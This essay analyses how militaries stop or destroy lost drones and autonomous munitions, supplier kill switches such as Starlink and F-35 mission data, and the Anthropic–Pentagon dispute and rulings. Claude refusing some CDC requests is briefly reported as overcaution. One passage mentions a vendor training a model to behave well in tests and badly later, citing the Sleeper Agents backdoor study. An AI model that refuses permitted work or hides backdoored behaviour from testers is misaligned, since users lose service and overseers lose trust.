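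The commanders could not have known that the link would come back, and they had to act before the aircraft reached the border. Suppose a drone is 50 km from a border and flying towards it at 300 km/h. It will cross in ten minutes. If a fighter already beside it needs one minute to attack, and the commander wants three more in reserve in case the missile misses, the crew has six minutes to try to restore the link. A loitering munition 6 km from a village and flying towards it at 120 km/h will arrive in three minutes. If the commander again sets aside four minutes for the attack, the crew has no time to try to restore the link.

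The fighter also has to find the drone. In September 2017, the U.S. Air Force lost the link to an MQ-1B, a smaller relative of the Reaper, and could not restore it. Investigators had not found the wreckage when they finished their work.

### The Russian drone shot down over Ukraine

In early October 2024, video appeared of a Russian fighter near Kostyantynivka, in eastern Ukraine, shooting down an S-70 Okhotnik, a Russian combat drone as big as a fighter jet. Analysts thought Russia had probably lost control of the drone, possibly because of Ukrainian jamming, according to the BBC's *Mystery of Russia's secret weapon downed in Ukraine*. The fighter was apparently a Su-57, the type the S-70 is designed to work with, and its pilot may have been trying to restore contact.

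Neither government commented officially, so it is not known who gave the order or how long the drone was out of control. Jennings, in *Ukraine conflict*, reported that unnamed Russian defence officials had told Russian news channels that the drone malfunctioned on a test flight and the fighter accompanying it shot it down for safety reasons. But photographs of the wreck showed what looked like part of a glide bomb, which suggests a combat mission.

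The BBC's account gives a different motive, that Russia wanted to keep the S-70, one of about four prototypes, out of enemy hands. This is more convincing, because the drone was flying into Ukrainian-held territory that Russia was bombing anyway. If that was the aim, it only partly succeeded, because the wreck still gave away some of the drone's secrets. Ukrainian investigators reached it quickly, and a Ukrainian aviation expert concluded from photographs alone that the drone's round engine nozzle and many rivets would make it easier for radar to detect. Military intelligence later identified dozens of Western-made components, according to The War Zone's *Russia’s S-70 Hunter Flying Wing Drone Downed In Ukraine*.

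### The stealth drone in Iran

A lost drone is more valuable to its captor if it comes down intact. In late 2011, an American RQ-170 stealth reconnaissance drone came down in eastern Iran. It was an Air Force design flying under the authority of the Central Intelligence Agency. According to Fox News' *U.S. considered sending commandos to get drone downed in Iran*, a US official said that it had developed mechanical problems and its remote pilots had lost control. An Iranian general said his forces had caught it in an "electronic ambush" and brought it down with little damage (PRI's *Iran displays what it says captured top secret US drone* (2013)). The aircraft shown on Iranian television looked nearly intact, although some in the Pentagon suggested it was a mock-up.

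After an RQ-170 drone went down in Iran, American officials considered sending a team to retrieve it, sending a team to blow it up, or bombing it from the air, a senior official confirmed in Fox News' *U.S. weighed options to recover, destroy drone in Iran*. They rejected all three options because, according to Defense One's *US weighed 3 options for destroying downed RQ-170* (2011), they feared that such an operation might lead Iran to declare war.

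The officials' restraint seems sensible. The drone was no longer a danger to anyone, while a raid could have killed people on both sides and started a much larger conflict. A built-in explosive charge would have made a raid unnecessary, but it could have gone off by accident.

### Wiping the software by remote control

On 14 March 2023, a Russian Su-27 fighter hit the propeller of a US MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea. *US had to crash drone in Black Sea after damage* (Stewart, Ali and Singh, 2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesman said the damage had made the drone "basically unflyable" and that US forces essentially had to crash it into the sea. They did so because of the damage rather than any failure to obey commands. The operators still had a link to the drone, and CNN reported that they used the link to wipe its sensitive software as it descended (European Security & Defence).

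General Mark Milley, then the most senior US officer, said the drone had probably broken up and lay under 4,000 to 5,000 feet (1,200 to 1,500 m) of water. "We are quite confident that whatever was of value is no longer of value," he told reporters (CBS News). Russia probably recovered some debris anyway. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *CNN: Russia likely retrieved debris of US drone* (2023) cites a Crimean outlet whose source said debris had been raised from a depth of 900 m near Sevastopol. Wiping the software was therefore a useful precaution, although there is no public evidence of how much the operators erased.

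Remote wiping needs a working command link, so it is least useful for a weapon that has stopped receiving commands. A munition could be programmed to wipe itself whenever it lost its link, but then a few seconds of jamming might erase the software that kept it in the air. A safer design would encrypt the stored software and keep the key in a memory chip that goes blank without power. When the munition crashed and its battery failed, the key would disappear without an order, though the enemy would still get the motor, the sensors and the explosive.

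Wiping also destroys evidence. If a munition attacked a harvester because of a software fault, the owner would want its records to find out whether other munitions of the same type had the fault. The munition could preserve these records by sending them back during the flight, at least while the return link worked. After a Reaper's engine failed in the Middle East in 2025, investigators used the aircraft's data logs to trace the fault to a worn wire, without recovering the aircraft.

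### Protecting people and protecting secrets

That Reaper also shows how the two reasons for destroying a drone can conflict. On 31 August 2025, it lost all engine power after a 19-hour mission. Its crew, who were in South Dakota, glided it for nearly ten minutes. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, a liaison officer told them to make a soft landing to preserve the aircraft, and they changed the landing site a few times to limit damage and avoid populated areas. The landing gear collapsed, but nobody was hurt.

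A soft landing on empty ground protects the people below but leaves an enemy a well-preserved drone to study. US forces removed the sensitive equipment and demolished the rest on site, at a total loss of $23.6 million. The investigators did not identify who ordered the demolition. White (2026), in *US destroyed a lost Reaper drone after hard landing in Middle East*, notes that US forces commonly bomb disabled aircraft to keep enemies from getting them. US forces did this to two special operations planes in Iran in April 2026.

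Whoever decides whether to destroy a drone to protect people often has only minutes, and needs to know where it is heading, who lives there and which fighter jets are near. The commander who controls the local airspace is usually best placed to decide. In another Reaper accident, a failed generator had left the battery too weak for a safe return. Supervisors told the crew to ditch the drone in the mountains (U.S. Air Force), a decision that did not require knowing how secret its cameras were.

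When the aim is to keep technology from an enemy, there is usually more time to decide, because a wreck does not move by itself. The decision also requires different knowledge: what was on board, how much of it the enemy already has, and what a strike on the wreck might provoke. If the wreck is in a country that is not at war with the owner, only the owner's political leaders should decide. A local commander who had bombed the RQ-170 on his own authority could have started a war to protect surveillance equipment.

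An armed force's orders could set separate rules for destroying a drone to protect people and destroying one to protect secrets. Local commanders could destroy a drone in flight to protect people, without asking anyone, wherever their forces were already allowed to fire. Destroying a wreck to protect secrets would need approval from the organisation that owned the technology, and a strike on another country's soil would need approval from the government. A single rule for both cases would probably be too slow for a drone approaching a village or too permissive for a wreck in a foreign desert.

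### Drones that stray into NATO countries

When a drone crosses a border, a country that did not launch it may have to stop it. On the night of 9–10 September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Poland, and Polish and allied fighters shot down only a few of them. Poland considered the incursion deliberate. Many of the drones that entered the Baltic states in 2026 were Ukrainian drones headed for targets in Russia. Local officials said that Russian electronic warfare had sent them off course, according to AFP's *French NATO jets shoot down stray drone in Latvia* (2026).

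NATO fighters shot down Ukrainian drones over Estonia in May, and over Latvia in June and August (The Straits Times' *NATO fighter shoots down drone in Lithuania* (2026)). It is unclear whether Ukraine could have stopped any of them first. Some of its long-range drones have satellite links, so a crew that noticed a drone was off course might have been able to turn it back. If a drone has no link and follows a programmed route, its crew cannot control it after launch.

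Ukraine could help by giving the Baltic states a separate stop code for each drone that flies near them. But if Russia stole the codes, it could bring down a whole raid, so Ukraine would have good reason to refuse. A direct telephone line between air defence centres would be safer, if Ukrainian staff could tell which drone the caller meant. That could be difficult, as Estonia detected around a dozen drones near its border during one attack on 1 September (Myronyshena (2026), in *Estonia, Romania report drone incursions amid Russian and Ukrainian aerial attacks*). Estonia's foreign minister has said that stray Ukrainian drones are worth accepting for the sake of Russia's defeat (Костенко (2026), in *В Естонії прокоментували падіння на території НАТО українських дронів*). Estonia is therefore less likely to press Ukraine for either arrangement, regardless of who is legally liable for damage.

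A country may defend its own airspace, but the Baltic states rely on other allies' fighters. At its July 2026 summit in Ankara, NATO decided that fighter pilots could destroy drones and other objects that threatened those states, according to Ракурс's *Истребители НАТО получили разрешение уничтожать дроны над странами Балтии*. NATO jets had already shot down drones there in May and June, so the decision probably simplified or extended an existing authority. When allied fighters shot down a drone over Romania for the first time, also in July, they were "under NATO command and control" (The Jerusalem Post's *Romania shoots down drone in airspace incursion for first time*). It is not clear from these reports whether the host government must approve each shot, or who decides that a drone is a threat.

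Even with permission to fire, forces must still judge whether firing is wise. On 11 November, a drone flew from Belarus into Lithuania, briefly entered Poland and then returned. NATO jets identified it near the city of Kaunas but held fire because it was over an urban area. They later tried and failed twice to destroy it, and it flew on into Latvia. Fragments of a missile that missed were found in northern Lithuania (Daily Baltic's *NATO jets fail twice to shoot down drone over Lithuania* (2026)).

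The time a shootdown takes varies widely. In September, a drone that probably carried explosives spent about half an hour over Lithuania before Italian jets destroyed it above a remote rural area (Daily Baltic, *NATO fighters destroy drone over Kaišiadorys district*, 2026). In October, Romanian F-16s shot down two suspected Russian Geran-4 drones over the Black Sea, the first of which had spent only about two minutes in Romanian airspace (Greet, *Romanian F-16s Shoot Down Russian Drones Inside Romanian Airspace*, 2026). A Geran-4 can reach 500 km/h (Rozouvan, *Ukraine's defence intelligence reveals Russia's jet-powered Geran-4 OWA UAV components*, 2026), so even in two minutes it could cover almost 17 km.

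### What carries over to autonomous weapons

The Reapers and the RQ-170 were remotely piloted. The S-70 may have had more autonomy, but it also seems to have relied on a link. A missile works equally well against an autonomous weapon, because its effect doesn't depend on whether a person or software chose the target's course.

Time matters more with an autonomous weapon, because it could attack someone before the fighter arrives. With the Reaper over Afghanistan, the commanders worried mainly about where it would go and where it would fall. If the crew of the hypothetical munition discovered a fault ten minutes after launch, and interception took half an hour as it did in Lithuania, the munition would fly another 60 km in search of targets and run out of power just as the fighter arrived.

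An autonomous weapon's path is also harder to predict. The Reaper held a course, so ground controllers could pick an empty place to shoot it down. A munition searching for vehicles turns often and may dive at any moment. The interceptor could be at risk too, if the weapon can attack aircraft and its fault affects how it identifies them.

Straying over a border would also be more dangerous for a munition that selects its own targets than for a drone that flies to fixed coordinates. If the drone's navigation fails, it will probably crash in a field or a forest. If the munition that mistakes harvesters for armoured vehicles drifted into Lithuania in August, it could attack one of the many harvesters working there.

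### Shooting down a swarm

The 2009 interception took one fighter and one missile. If a software fault affected 300 munitions in flight at once, and each missile fired at them had an 80% chance of hitting, destroying them all would take about 375 missiles. The first 300 missiles would leave about 60 munitions flying, a second shot at each of those would leave about 12, and so on. At six missiles per fighter, 375 missiles is the full load of about 63 fighters.

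The table assumes $450,000 per missile, roughly what the United States has paid for recent Sidewinders, and $50,000 per munition.

| | One Reaper | 300 munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Value of what the owner shoots down | $13 million | $15 million |
| Missiles | 1 | 375 |
| Cost of the missiles | $450,000 | $169 million |
| Fighters | 1 | 63 |

The missiles would cost about 11 times as much as the swarm, but that alone is not a reason to hold fire, because the lives of the people below are worth far more than the munitions. The obstacle is the number of fighters needed. Few air forces could get 63 armed fighters to one place within half an hour, and there would be no time to land and reload. The 80% hit rate is also optimistic for such a small target. A heat-seeking missile that can hit a Reaper's engine may not be able to find a 15 kg munition with an electric motor.

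Guns and small interceptor drones are much cheaper. Ukraine uses interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars each, so 375 of them might cost $1 million or $2 million. They are fast enough to catch the hypothetical munition, but they have to start nearby. An interceptor flying at 250 km/h is 130 km/h faster than the munition, so it would need 11.5 minutes to catch one that had a 25 km lead and was flying directly away. Hundreds of interceptors would also need either many crews or enough autonomy to pick their own targets, and autonomous interceptors would need a way for someone to stop them too.

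Interception is much more practical when other safeguards have already stopped most of the weapons. If permission timers worked in 98% of the 300 munitions, only six would keep flying, and two fighters could probably shoot them down. But if the timers ran on the same faulty software as the rest of the munition, all 300 timers might fail together, leaving far too many munitions to intercept.

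## Switches held by manufacturers and supplier states

Sellers often keep some control over military equipment after handing it over, because it depends on software, data and services that only they provide. If a whole type of munition develops a fault, the manufacturer might be able to stop those already launched, or at least keep others from taking off. But the same control could let an outsider disarm a force in the middle of a war.

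### How a supplier can stop equipment it has sold

The fastest methods cut off a service. Some software runs on the supplier's servers, and the user's device only sends requests and displays the answers. If the supplier closes the account, the software stops working within seconds. A satellite company can also block one terminal or switch off coverage over a whole area.

A licence can be a small signed file that sets how long the software may run. If the supplier has to renew it every 30 days, the supplier can stop the software within 30 days by not renewing it. The supplier cannot use a licence to stop the software if the licence has no expiry date and no online check.

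A supplier that can install updates directly can also install one that disables the equipment, perhaps by mistake. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. An armed force can guard against this by testing each update before installing it. Testing doesn't help if the updates stop, because known faults and security holes then remain unfixed.

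| What the supplier withholds | Effect on the equipment | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud access | The software stops answering | Seconds |
| Satellite service | The command link fails | Seconds |
| Licence renewal | The software refuses to start | Days to a year |
| Software updates | Faults and security holes remain | Weeks to years |
| Mission data, such as descriptions of enemy radars | The equipment recognises new threats less well | Weeks to months |
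| Spare parts | Fewer vehicles or aircraft are fit to use | Months to years |

If an air force has 60 jets and a lack of parts grounds 5% of those still flying each month, about 44 could still fly after six months and 32 after a year. A determined owner can keep aircraft flying much longer. Iran bought 79 F-14 fighters from the United States before its 1979 revolution and lost American support soon afterwards. It kept some of them flying for four decades by making or smuggling parts and stripping grounded aircraft.

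A slow loss of function gives a supplier political leverage but is a poor safety measure. If a munition starts attacking harvesters, its owner needs to stop using it immediately, and a shortage of motors months later would come too late.

### Could the United States disable allied F-35s?

In March 2025, the United States briefly stopped sending weapons to Ukraine and sharing intelligence with it. European countries that had bought the F-35, an American stealth fighter, began to ask whether the United States could disable their jets. A spokesman for Hensoldt, a German maker of military electronics, told the newspaper *Bild* that an F-35 "kill switch" was more than a rumour, but that it would be much easier to ground the jets through their mission planning system.

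The Pentagon office that runs the F-35 programme replied that there was no kill switch. Belgium's chief of defence said he had no indication that anyone could disable the jets remotely, and Switzerland's defence ministry also rejected the idea. No public evidence of a remote switch appears to have emerged since.

The denials are probably accurate, but a country might still be unable to fight for long without American help. An F-35 relies on mission data files to recognise the radars and missiles it meets. Specialists prepare most of these files at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, where several partner countries have staff in shared laboratories. The jet would still fly without new files, but it might fail to recognise a radar the enemy had recently modified.

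Spare parts are a further constraint, because most F-35 users draw on an international pool that the Pentagon manages. The pool was short of parts even in normal times. The US Government Accountability Office found that American F-35s were fit for a mission only about 55% of the time in early 2023.

The United States can also refuse to deliver the aircraft. In 2019 it removed Türkiye from the F-35 programme because the country had bought Russian air defence missiles, and Türkiye never received the jets Lockheed Martin had already built for it.

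If the United States used this leverage against an ally, other customers would look elsewhere. Even the argument about it had some effect. In the same month, Portugal's defence minister cited American unpredictability when he discussed his country's next fighter. The risk of losing those customers makes a deliberate cut-off unlikely but not impossible, and a buyer has to plan for a jet's whole service life of 30 years or more.

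### Starlink in Ukraine

A supplier of satellite service can act within seconds. Ukrainian troops have relied on SpaceX's Starlink network since the first weeks of the 2022 invasion, and two stories about its coverage that September are disputed.

Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) said that Musk, who runs SpaceX, had told engineers to switch off Starlink coverage near Crimea as Ukrainian sea drones approached the Russian fleet. The drones lost their connection and washed ashore. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on and that he had refused an urgent Ukrainian request to activate it. Isaacson then accepted that he had misunderstood, and corrected his account.

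In July 2025, Reuters reported a different episode, in which SpaceX did withdraw existing coverage. According to three people familiar with the order, Musk told a senior engineer in late September 2022 to cut service in areas that included part of the Kherson region, where Ukraine was counter-attacking. At least 100 terminals lost service, troops lost contact with each other, and artillery units struggled to aim. SpaceX called the reporting inaccurate. A few months before the report, Musk had said that Starlink would never turn off its terminals in Ukraine, however much he disagreed with the country's policy.

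Even by Musk's account of the Crimean case, a company decided where an army could use its weapons. The October 2026 restrictions on SpaceX's military service suggest that this dependence continues.

Cutting a link is also different from giving a stop order. The sea drones drifted because they needed a pilot. An autonomous weapon would follow its lost-link behaviour, which might be to carry on attacking, and its owner could no longer use the satellite link to call it off. The loss of service would eventually stop a weapon with a permission timer. But a supplier that cut the service to prevent an attack, without knowing how the customer had programmed the weapon, could make the attack harder to stop.

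### The clause in the 2026 memorandum

The United States has decided that companies should not have this power over its own military AI. The White House memorandum that ordered the new Directive 3000.09 also requires security agencies to use "contractual clauses or other means" to ensure that no company or adversary is in a position to "prevent use of" an AI system that personnel rely on, disable or degrade it, or "materially modify" it.

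The clause covers a company's capability as well as its conduct, so a hidden off switch would be a problem even if the company never used it. The clause applies only to AI systems, which excludes satellite networks, but cutting a satellite link that an AI system needs would arguably "prevent use of" that system.

The clause is unclear about which actions the government can approve. The words "without Federal Government knowledge and approval" come directly after "materially modify" and may apply only to modifications. If so, a company may be barred from disabling a system even at the government's request. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, a former National Security Agency official, applies the condition to disabling and degrading as well. His reading is more sensible, because a government that finds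 a dangerous fault may want the manufacturer's help to shut the system down.

As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy, including contracts on which they are subcontractors. Agencies can terminate "for default", which treats the company as having broken its obligations, or "for convenience", which requires no fault and normally entitles the company to payment for work already done. An agency head can grant a waiver for up to a year, but must report it to two presidential advisers within 30 days.

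The memorandum instructs agencies, so it will affect companies mainly through their contracts. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) advises AI suppliers to watch for the new terms. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, had "absolutely no question" that the memorandum came out of the dispute with Anthropic (Freedberg, *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, 2026).

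### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The fullest public account of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. The terms of use barred using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept these two because it thought Claude was not reliable enough for either purpose.

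On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused, and Hegseth chose the designation.

The Pentagon's best argument was that a military cannot plan around a supplier that might object during an operation. According to Under Secretary Emil Michael, Anthropic's leaders told the department at a meeting in December 2025 that it should call them in real time if it needed an exception to a limit. A unit whose munition had 20 minutes of power left would have little time to wait for a company's answer.

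Michael also cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), he wrote that these raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Thayer (2026) makes the government's case well in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty.

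Anthropic answered that it had set its limits openly, in a contract, and had never tried to stop a particular operation. Before the designation, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use its executive had asked about. He also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. In this view, the Pentagon was free to reject the terms but had no reason to treat the company as a saboteur.

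### What a vendor can do to a model on a government network

A trained AI model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, which determine how it responds. When a customer uses a model on the vendor's servers, the vendor can refuse requests, add filters or quickly replace the model. Anthropic instead supplied Claude to the Pentagon or its main contractor, and did not control the model after that.

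Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not "access, alter, or shut down" a deployed model or see what users typed into it. The government version had a monitor that scored requests for risk, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the monitor could not block anything. The two limits were therefore only contractual promises, which Anthropic had no technical means to enforce.

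The government's position changed as this became clear. On 17 March, Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later, in a second declaration, he discussed only the risk from new versions. The government's lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was not the department's "true concern".

The argument about new versions is much stronger. The Pentagon will want newer, better models, and Anthropic trains each one. It could train a model to refuse certain military tasks, or to behave well in tests and badly later. There is some experimental evidence for the second possibility. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did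 not reliably remove this behaviour.

Restrictions can also hinder users when the supplier has no bad intent. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the standard commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem.

The Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new version of Claude before approving it, and can keep the old one if they distrust its replacement. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Changing suppliers would not remove the risk, because a rival company could hide the same kind of flaw. Anthropic's technical power over the Pentagon therefore looks more like American control of F-35 mission data than SpaceX's control of Starlink. Anthropic could withhold new versions and let the Pentagon's AI fall behind over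 months, but it could not switch off a model during a battle.

This is also why the memorandum's clause does not clearly cover the dispute that inspired it. A company that has a contractual limit but no means of enforcing it arguably lacks the "capability to prevent use". The government could reply that the threat of a lawsuit or a cancelled contract would deter commanders almost as effectively.

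### What the courts decided

On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a proper chance to respond. The designation rested on a law about the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She read that law as covering covert acts, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. She also noted that Michael had emailed Amodei the day after the designation saying they were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with a genuine fear of sabotage.

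On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result on a separate designation under a broader law from 2018. The judges held, two to one, that this law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Bot Mutiny quotes the majority as writing that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The lack of a remote kill switch did not persuade the majority, which reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version and that the Pentagon cannot use AI that stays "trapped in amber".

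Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought that "manipulate", in a list with words such as "sabotage", meant deliberate deception. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Her warning is persuasive because every AI company shapes its model through training, so on the majority's reading almost any of them could count as a security risk for refusing a contract term.

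Anthropic's lawyer had told the court in May that the government could simply decline to buy a product that didn't meet its needs (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). Declining to buy addresses the concern about the Pentagon's own purchases better than the concern about contractors, who may have built Claude into other products. The majority accepted that the Secretary could make a "clean break" instead of examining contractors' uses one by one.

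The two rulings can both stand because they apply different laws. The government had made this argument in early September, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. The second designation therefore remains in force.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC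 v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November, and the court appears not to have decided on the petition by early December. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was also likely to appeal against Lin's ruling.

### A power to stop or a duty to warn

The case for keeping suppliers away from the off switch is strong. A manufacturer does not know what is happening on the battlefield, so it might disable the hypothetical munition because of the harvester fault while troops were relying on the munition to cover their retreat. It is also outside the chain of command, and may have investors or foreign customers to please. A manufacturer's master key would be an even better target for theft than one army's codes, because it could stop every customer's munitions at once.

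Removing a supplier's power to stop a single munition in flight barely reduces safety. The company would have to learn of the problem, decide and act within 40 minutes, and the operator can already send an abort order.

The lack of a manufacturer's switch matters more when a fault affects a whole type of munition. If a US unit in the Middle East, another in the Pacific and the Dutch army all report a problem in the same week, the manufacturer may be the first to notice that it is the same one. It may also be the only organisation that could halt the munition everywhere. The US commanders cannot bind each other, and neither can the Netherlands and Poland. Without a switch, the manufacturer has to persuade each of them separately.

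A duty to warn could preserve most of this benefit. American civil aviation rules already require a manufacturer to report certain dangerous failures to the Federal Aviation Administration within 24 hours, and the agency then decides whether to ground that type of aircraft. A weapons manufacturer could similarly be required to report which software versions have the fault, what triggers it and whether the munition is safe to use in the meantime.

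The reporting deadline affects how many faulty munitions forces launch before they learn of the fault. Suppose forces around the world launch 20 a day. If the manufacturer reports the fault within 24 hours and everyone stops at once, they launch up to 20 more. US contract rules allow suppliers 60 days to report counterfeit parts and some serious defects. If the manufacturer took that long, forces could launch another 1,200.

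However, a manufacturer can only warn about problems it knows about. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, and a munition's maker may know equally little about its use in combat. Armed forces would therefore have to send fault reports to the manufacturer, removing secret details where necessary. The company might also keep quiet to protect its sales or avoid lawsuits, and a commander who badly needs the weapon might ignore the warning. It would help to send each warning to a safety office outside the purchasing chain as well, and to require a written reply within a day saying whether units had stopped using the munition.

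If a warning seems too weak, the manufacturer and the government could share control. Stored munitions could accept a disabling update only if both had digitally signed it. The manufacturer could then prepare a worldwide halt within hours, but could not impose it alone. The government should still be able to stop its own munitions without the manufacturer's signature, in case the company is slow, bankrupt or unwilling. This arrangement would satisfy the memorandum under Nguyen's reading of the clause, but perhaps not under the stricter reading.

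Allied buyers need a similar guarantee from Washington. The United States now demands that no supplier be able to disable its military AI, but its allies depend on American data, parts and satellites without an equivalent guarantee. If the Netherlands bought the munition from an American company, it would want its own key to stop the weapon, and no American key that could stop it without Dutch consent. It would also want to receive the manufacturer's warning at the same time as the Pentagon. Otherwise, Dutch crews could keep launching a munition that American units had already grounded.

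## Who answers when a system is not stopped

Suppose the loitering munition hits a bus full of refugees half an hour after launch. Investigators would want to know who should have called it off and whether that person broke the law. The main legal rule dates from 1977, long before armies had munitions that could spend 40 minutes choosing a target.

### The duty to cancel an attack

The duty to cancel or suspend an attack under Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I arises once it "becomes apparent" that the attack is unlawful. Expected harm to civilians triggers the duty only if it is excessive, meaning that it outweighs the military advantage, so a few civilians near an important target may not be enough. Discovering that the munition has misidentified a bus as a troop carrier would trigger the duty.

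The article does not specify to whom this must become apparent. Its rules on checking targets before an attack apply to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but the duty to cancel is not limited to them. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, reads that duty as a "special and personal obligation" on every member of the armed forces who, during an operation, learns something the planners did not know.

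His examples come from NATO's 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia. On 14 April, planners began to doubt that a convoy they had already attacked was purely military. They suspended the attack for more than 20 minutes while a slower aircraft took a closer look, and cancelled it when they learned the convoy included civilian vehicles. In another case, a pilot had already launched a guided weapon at a radar when he noticed a church nearby, so he steered the weapon into woods. The duty can therefore continue after launch, at least while someone can still redirect the weapon.

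One objection is that individual soldiers cannot judge a large operation from where they are. A tank driver with orders to destroy one bridge may not know that the plan depends on destroying every bridge on the river. Quéguiner replies that a driver who sees civilians sheltering under the bridge must at least pause and ask for confirmation. This reply is persuasive because the planners probably don't know the civilians are there.

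A munition that selects its own targets has no driver or pilot. Its camera may record the refugees, but their presence becomes apparent to a person only if someone is watching the images. If no one is, the duty depends on information from elsewhere, which may reach the armed force without reaching anyone who can act on it.

On 3 October 2015, an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by the charity Médecins Sans Frontières, and killed 42 people. According to the US military's investigation, the aircraft opened fire at 2:08 a.m. The charity told an American officer at Bagram air base at 2:20, but the commander and his headquarters did not realise the mistake until 2:37, after the crew had stopped firing. In those 17 minutes, a munition travelling at 120 km/h would have flown 34 km.

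The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) says attackers must do everything feasible to collect and analyse up-to-date information before launch and, as far as they can, during the attack. This is stricter than a test that counts only the commander's own knowledge, under which an army could avoid the duty by passing messages slowly. On the ICRC's reading, a headquarters that had no way to pass the charity's call to the gunship might already have failed in its duties.

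### Launching a weapon that nobody can call back

The treaty text has no exception for a commander whose munition cannot receive orders, but the ICRC describes the duty as doing "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend the attack. A commander who has no way to stop the munition probably does not breach that duty, though he may have broken the law earlier by launching it.

The ICRC argues that a commander who launches the munition has not chosen the particular target, or the time and place of the strike. It concludes that he must be satisfied that every strike the munition might make would be lawful, anywhere in its area and at any time in its flight, including after changes he could reasonably foresee. If refugees have used the road every afternoon for a week, their arrival is foreseeable.

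The ICRC thinks the law may require a commander to choose a weapon that lets people intervene before a strike, if using one is feasible. A built-in safeguard such as a self-deactivation mechanism does not by itself satisfy the duty to take precautions.

The ICRC also says designers must let users monitor these weapons and deactivate them in time. It says weapons without that ability must have an effective self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism, plus a back-up. It is less clear that existing law requires all this. The ICRC acknowledges that states disagree about what the law requires, and wants a new treaty to settle the question. Even its proposal for that treaty would require supervision and deactivation only "to the maximum extent feasible".

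In a similar debate about precision weapons, Quéguiner argues that the law does not oblige states to buy them, but does oblige states that have them to use them where practicable. By analogy, a commander with both recallable and non-recallable munitions should send the recallable ones over farmland. But an army that had bought only non-recallable munitions would have no such duty, which would give it a reason not to buy recallable ones.

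Quéguiner dismisses this worry for precision weapons, because armies want them for military reasons anyway. The worry is more serious for stop-order receivers, which do not help a munition hit its target.

The United States has signed but not ratified Additional Protocol I, but the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* still lists cancelling or suspending an attack in light of new information as a possible precaution. It treats the rules on attacks as duties of the people who use a weapon, not of the weapon itself. For autonomous weapons, it suggests that feasible precautions may include monitoring the weapon or building in a mechanism that deactivates it after a certain period. A permission timer would go further because it can stop the weapon sooner if contact is lost.

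*The July 2023 Revision of the DoD Law of War Manual*, from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point, discusses a change that tells commanders to presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the available information indicates otherwise. The institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* adds that commanders must decide in good faith on the information available and take feasible precautions to verify targets. This presumption is easy to apply to a vehicle that a crew can see, but much harder to apply in advance to whichever vehicle a munition may select half an hour later.

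The United States and the ICRC agree that people remain responsible and that the launch decision is crucial. They differ mainly on how much uncertainty a commander may accept. In the US view, a weapon that nobody can recall may be lawful if the judgment at launch was sound. The ICRC would allow such weapons only where there are no civilians, which would rule out most farmland.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

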